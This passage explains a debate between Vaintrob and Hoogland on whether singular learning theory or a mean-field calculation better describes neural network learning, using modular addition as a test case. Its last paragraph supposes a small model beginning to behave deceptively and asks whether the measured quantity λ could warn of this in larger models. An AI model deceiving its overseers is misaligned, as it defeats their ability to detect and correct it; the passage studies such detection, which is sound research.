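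The other example is modular addition, which is addition on a clock face, where 9 + 7 = 4. Networks that learn it often memorize the training examples first and find the general rule later. Vaintrob cites a heuristic mean-field calculation, which treats each hidden neuron as an independent draw from one common distribution. The leading part of the free energy then comes from the number of neurons, each contributing a fixed amount, rather than from the shape of the loss around one special point. Singular learning theory predicts a coefficient that is a rational number, while the mean-field calculation gives a numerical integral. Experiments with an approximate form of Bayesian learning agreed with the mean-field prediction. For this task, the mean-field calculation was more useful than the theorem from singular learning theory, even though it was unproved, because it used a more relevant limit.

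Hoogland's talk indirectly suggests a reply to Vaintrob. Hoogland concedes that modeling ordinary training as Bayesian learning leaves "some kind of gap", and proposes to test the theory's predictions on networks trained in the usual way. On this view, the theory doesn't have to hold exactly, as long as it leads people to measurements that work. Vaintrob agrees that many of the measurements work and praises several, including one that tracks whether a network has memorized modular addition or learned the rule. The dispute is about what their success supports. In Vaintrob's view, the measurements rely on general links between thermodynamics and Bayesian learning, and would make sense even if singular learning theory did not describe the network.

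The answer affects how far people can trust such a measurement as a warning sign. If λ rises before a small model starts to behave deceptively, a researcher will want to know whether the same will happen in a model a thousand times larger. Singular learning theory and a mean-field theory can give the same prediction for the small model and different predictions for the large one, because they take different limits. Measuring λ at several model sizes could show which theory describes its growth. It would not show whether λ still rises before deception in the larger model, and researchers may have no confirmed case of deception in that model to check against.
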